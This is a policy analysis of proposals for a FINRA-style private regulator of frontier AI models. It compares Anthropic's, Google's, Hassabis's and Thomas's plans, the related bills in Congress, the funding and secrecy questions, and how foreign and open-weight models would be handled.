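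The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, was narrower. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of human control, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reported that only the Commerce Department could bring the case and that developers might pay the evaluators. Imminence would be very hard to prove for a model that nobody has released yet. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed Peach Bottom, it had to show only that it had lost reasonable assurance of safety. The Next Web reported that the bill would also have overridden some state laws, and that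 Anthropic promised to rewrite that part after safety advocates objected. In June Anthropic had said that Congress should leave state laws alone unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures.

Under Google's plan, each developer would publish a safety framework, and an auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would also attest that it had followed its framework. Audits against common technical standards would come later. The auditors would work from a fixed set of documents and send their reports to the FARO in confidence, whereas Anthropic wants evaluators to see unredacted risk reports and publish their own reviews. People had the same argument for decades about the secrecy of INPO's ratings.

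The American Medical Association is a weaker precedent than FINRA or NERC, though Google lists all three as private bodies that enforce binding rules under a government veto. The AMA is a voluntary association, and its drug council never had legal force. State boards license doctors.

Thomas says more than the others about who would sit on the board and what would make it act. Independent governors would outnumber those from industry by two or three, and a new governor would need majority support from both groups. The supervising agency could order the SRO to write a rule on a subject by a deadline, and could write the rule itself if the SRO's version was inadequate. Thomas thinks that, without this threat, the SRO would write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. That seems right, given how long the NASD ignored its dealers' pricing. He also expects developers to want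 their rivals inspected. The NASD's members mostly protected each other, but AI developers may compete harder than the Nasdaq dealers did.

Nobody has found an ideal supervisor for a private AI regulator. Fortune (2026) reported that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to SROs, but the energy regulator FERC and the FTC supervise private regulators under separate laws. The SEC's authority is over securities, so it would probably need a new statute to supervise AI. Thomas objects that the SEC has no technical expertise in AI and no clearances to assess biological or cyber threats. He prefers to split up the federal center and turn its testing staff into a new agency within the Commerce Department.

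The proposals also differ in which developers they would cover. Thomas would start with models trained using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, and Google would accept that number as a placeholder until there is a capability test. Anthropic would set the threshold at 10^25 but cover only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. A training threshold is easy to apply, but it may miss dangerous models as developers learn to train them with less computation. Hassabis avoids this problem by using benchmark scores, but a developer could try to score badly to escape the rules.

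Only Anthropic's framework openly considers absorption. It suggests that government should learn to do the evaluators' work, and that a public evaluation office could eventually supplement or replace them. Google, Hassabis and Thomas would keep the regulator private permanently.

### Licensed verifiers and the bills in Congress

Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets, in which private regulators would compete for developers' business. Government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license several regulators to achieve it. Each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The regulators would look for cheaper and better ways to reach the target, and government would check the results and withdraw licenses from those that fell short.

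This works best when government can measure the outcome, as it can by counting crashes by self-driving cars. The worst risks from frontier models are catastrophes that have not happened, so government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes the same expertise that it is short of.

States have tried weaker versions, in which private auditors check companies but don't write the rules. Illinois requires safety audits, and California adopted laws in October to set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills through June 2026, found that the strictest bills failed and those close to existing industry practice became law. Even so, California's process could give the country its first officially recognized AI auditors before Congress acts.

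Ball's plan, like the California bill that Leicht criticized, relies on protection from some lawsuits to attract developers. OpenAI now opposes blanket protection from liability, and Anthropic says compliance should bring no immunity under state law. Leaving out this protection is better for people harmed by a model, but it removes the main reason for a reluctant developer to join a voluntary scheme.

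None of the main bills in Congress has become law. Hashim and colleagues counted three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
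- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

All three bills give the main powers to a public agency. The FINRA model has had more support from developers and the Treasury than from the bills' sponsors. According to El Cronista, Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, so enacting any of the bills would probably require him to change his mind or Congress to override his veto.

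### From a voluntary agreement to a statute

Thomas sketches a way to begin before Congress acts. The president would use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, who would form an early version of the SRO. This body would write testing guidelines and send them to the federal center for approval. Agencies would then buy AI only from companies that followed the approved standards. Finally, Congress would make membership compulsory and the rules binding.

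One section of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the government bring competitors together to make agreements for national defense, and gives companies that carry them out a defense against antitrust suits. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. That agreement took effect in August, several months into the emergency, so the method is not immediate, though it is faster than legislation.

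The president would first have to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense, and the attorney general would have to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. Trump has dismissed the idea that AI will take over the world as a hoax, but his June executive order acknowledged that advanced AI raises new national security concerns, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). A finding about cyberattacks could build on that. The bigger obstacle is that his administration has already dropped one draft order for a supervised body.

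Companies would also have to agree to join, since the Act's provision for voluntary agreements can't force them. Zuckerberg signed an accord that left each company in charge of itself, but he reportedly lobbied against a common rulebook. If Meta stayed out, the members would pay for testing while Meta released models on its own schedule. Members' legal protection would cover only what they did under the agreement, and a plaintiff could argue that a joint delay went beyond it. The protection also would not bind competition authorities in Europe.

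The federal center, with its small budget and unsettled leadership, would then have to judge the guidelines. If it approved whatever the developers wrote, the standards would have the government's endorsement without much scrutiny. A strict review could take months, and the developers might not wait.

OpenAI also wants agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognized safety evaluation, which would give the standards their first real consequences. This condition would matter to a company that sells a lot to the government, but much less to one that earns its money from consumers or advertising. Agencies might ask for exceptions if the best model came from a company outside the agreement. Courts blocked President Biden's vaccine requirement for federal contractors because they thought it went beyond his authority over purchasing, and a rule about how a company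 trains all its models might face the same challenge.

The statute is the hardest step. It would have to create the supervising agency, make membership compulsory, establish a lasting antitrust exception and give the rules legal force. Thomas points out that the founding developers would gain an advantage, because the norms they set would probably survive into the law. That advantage encourages developers to join early, but it gives their competitors an equally good reason to oppose the bill. NERC had a draft law that most of its industry supported in 1999, but it took six more years and a blackout to get legislation passed.

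A voluntary agreement under the Act expires after five years unless the government renews it. If Congress has not acted by then, the country might have a group of large developers with antitrust protection and no power over anyone else. Writing an end date and a public review into the agreement could reduce this danger, but Thomas mentions neither. The British licensing authority for IVF also lacked an end date, but its founders had said openly that a public body should replace it.

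### Money, secrets and unproven tests

Industry funding is the most common objection to these plans, and FINRA's history supports it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* replies that member fees can pay for testing without annual appropriations, and that government would keep the final say over binding rules. Thomas would instead collect the money from companies that sell computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers, which he thinks would dilute any one developer's influence. But Google is a large computing provider and a frontier developer, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in other developers, so the levy would still come largely from companies with a stake in frontier AI. The statute Thomas proposes would set a minimum and maximum levy as a share of spending on computing, which would limit how far those companies could push it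 down.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that only neutral funders pay for deciding what counts as safe, that developers fund shared testing tools, and that institutions with a record of public service, such as RAND, do the evaluations. This is a better safeguard than adding a few seats for independent governors, but it requires a donor or a legislature to pay for the standards, and Congress has not funded the federal center generously.

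Hassabis would make voluntary testing compulsory once the method had proved "effective and robust", but he gives no date and doesn't say who decides. A developer that disliked the results could always argue that the method needed more work. The simplest remedy is a law that sets a deadline in advance. Anthropic's framework would do something like this if it became law, by requiring outside evaluation within six months of enactment.

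The case for waiting is that the tests are immature. Benchmarks stop being useful when every model scores highly, and a certificate for one version of a model may mean little after an update. Hassabis would revise the tests about every quarter and eventually keep some secret from developers so that they can't train their models to pass. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's processes and monitor it continuously. Google's procedural audits take a similar approach, but a company can follow its procedures and still release something dangerous. The commission on Three Mile Island made the same point about nuclear plants in 1979.

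A body with early access to every frontier model would also learn things that foreign spies want to know, a problem FINRA has never had. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a small group inside the intelligence agencies that would pass on information about threats but not write the tests. They would divide results into public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They want these rules in place before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more over time without set limits. Security clearances would also narrow the choice of staff, since many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals.

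Some supporters of private regulation worry about supervision by the president's appointees. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and auditing to a regulator under White House control. Thomas similarly argues for a board that the president can't fire. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, replies that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. No appeals court has held that, but the horseracing cases show that a board with too little supervision would risk being held unconstitutional.

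### Foreign models and foreign governments

An American regulator can keep a foreign model off American cloud services more easily than it can inspect the model's developer. Thomas would bar cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model until the SRO had certified the version they sold. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote on them.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control. Their makers have little reason to seek approval, so Thomas would put the duty on American companies that use them. The supervising agency would keep a list of models that had passed publicly funded tests, and a company that used one would have to attest that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas concedes that this would not stop a determined individual, but argues that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. That may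 be true of ordinary accidents, but a person who wants help with a biological weapon would download the model at home.

China could also refuse to cooperate. Its government called for a global AI organization open to all countries instead of one led by the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. The main incentive Hassabis offers foreign developers is access to the American market, which some Chinese developers may not need.

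Friendly governments might accept American test results if they had a say in producing them. Google suggests reciprocity agreements, under which partner countries would automatically treat a model verified by the FARO as verified. Nguyen and colleagues think allies would want more, and propose reserving places for them in the new body. Their proposal would also protect funding for research on privacy and rights, since the public would not trust an organization that measured only what companies and security agencies fear.

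Britain lost access to new American models in September, so it has reason to be cautious. Its government now wants to use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to build its own coalition of countries willing to regulate AI. The National reports that the prime minister will outline his ideas at the group's meeting in Florida in December.
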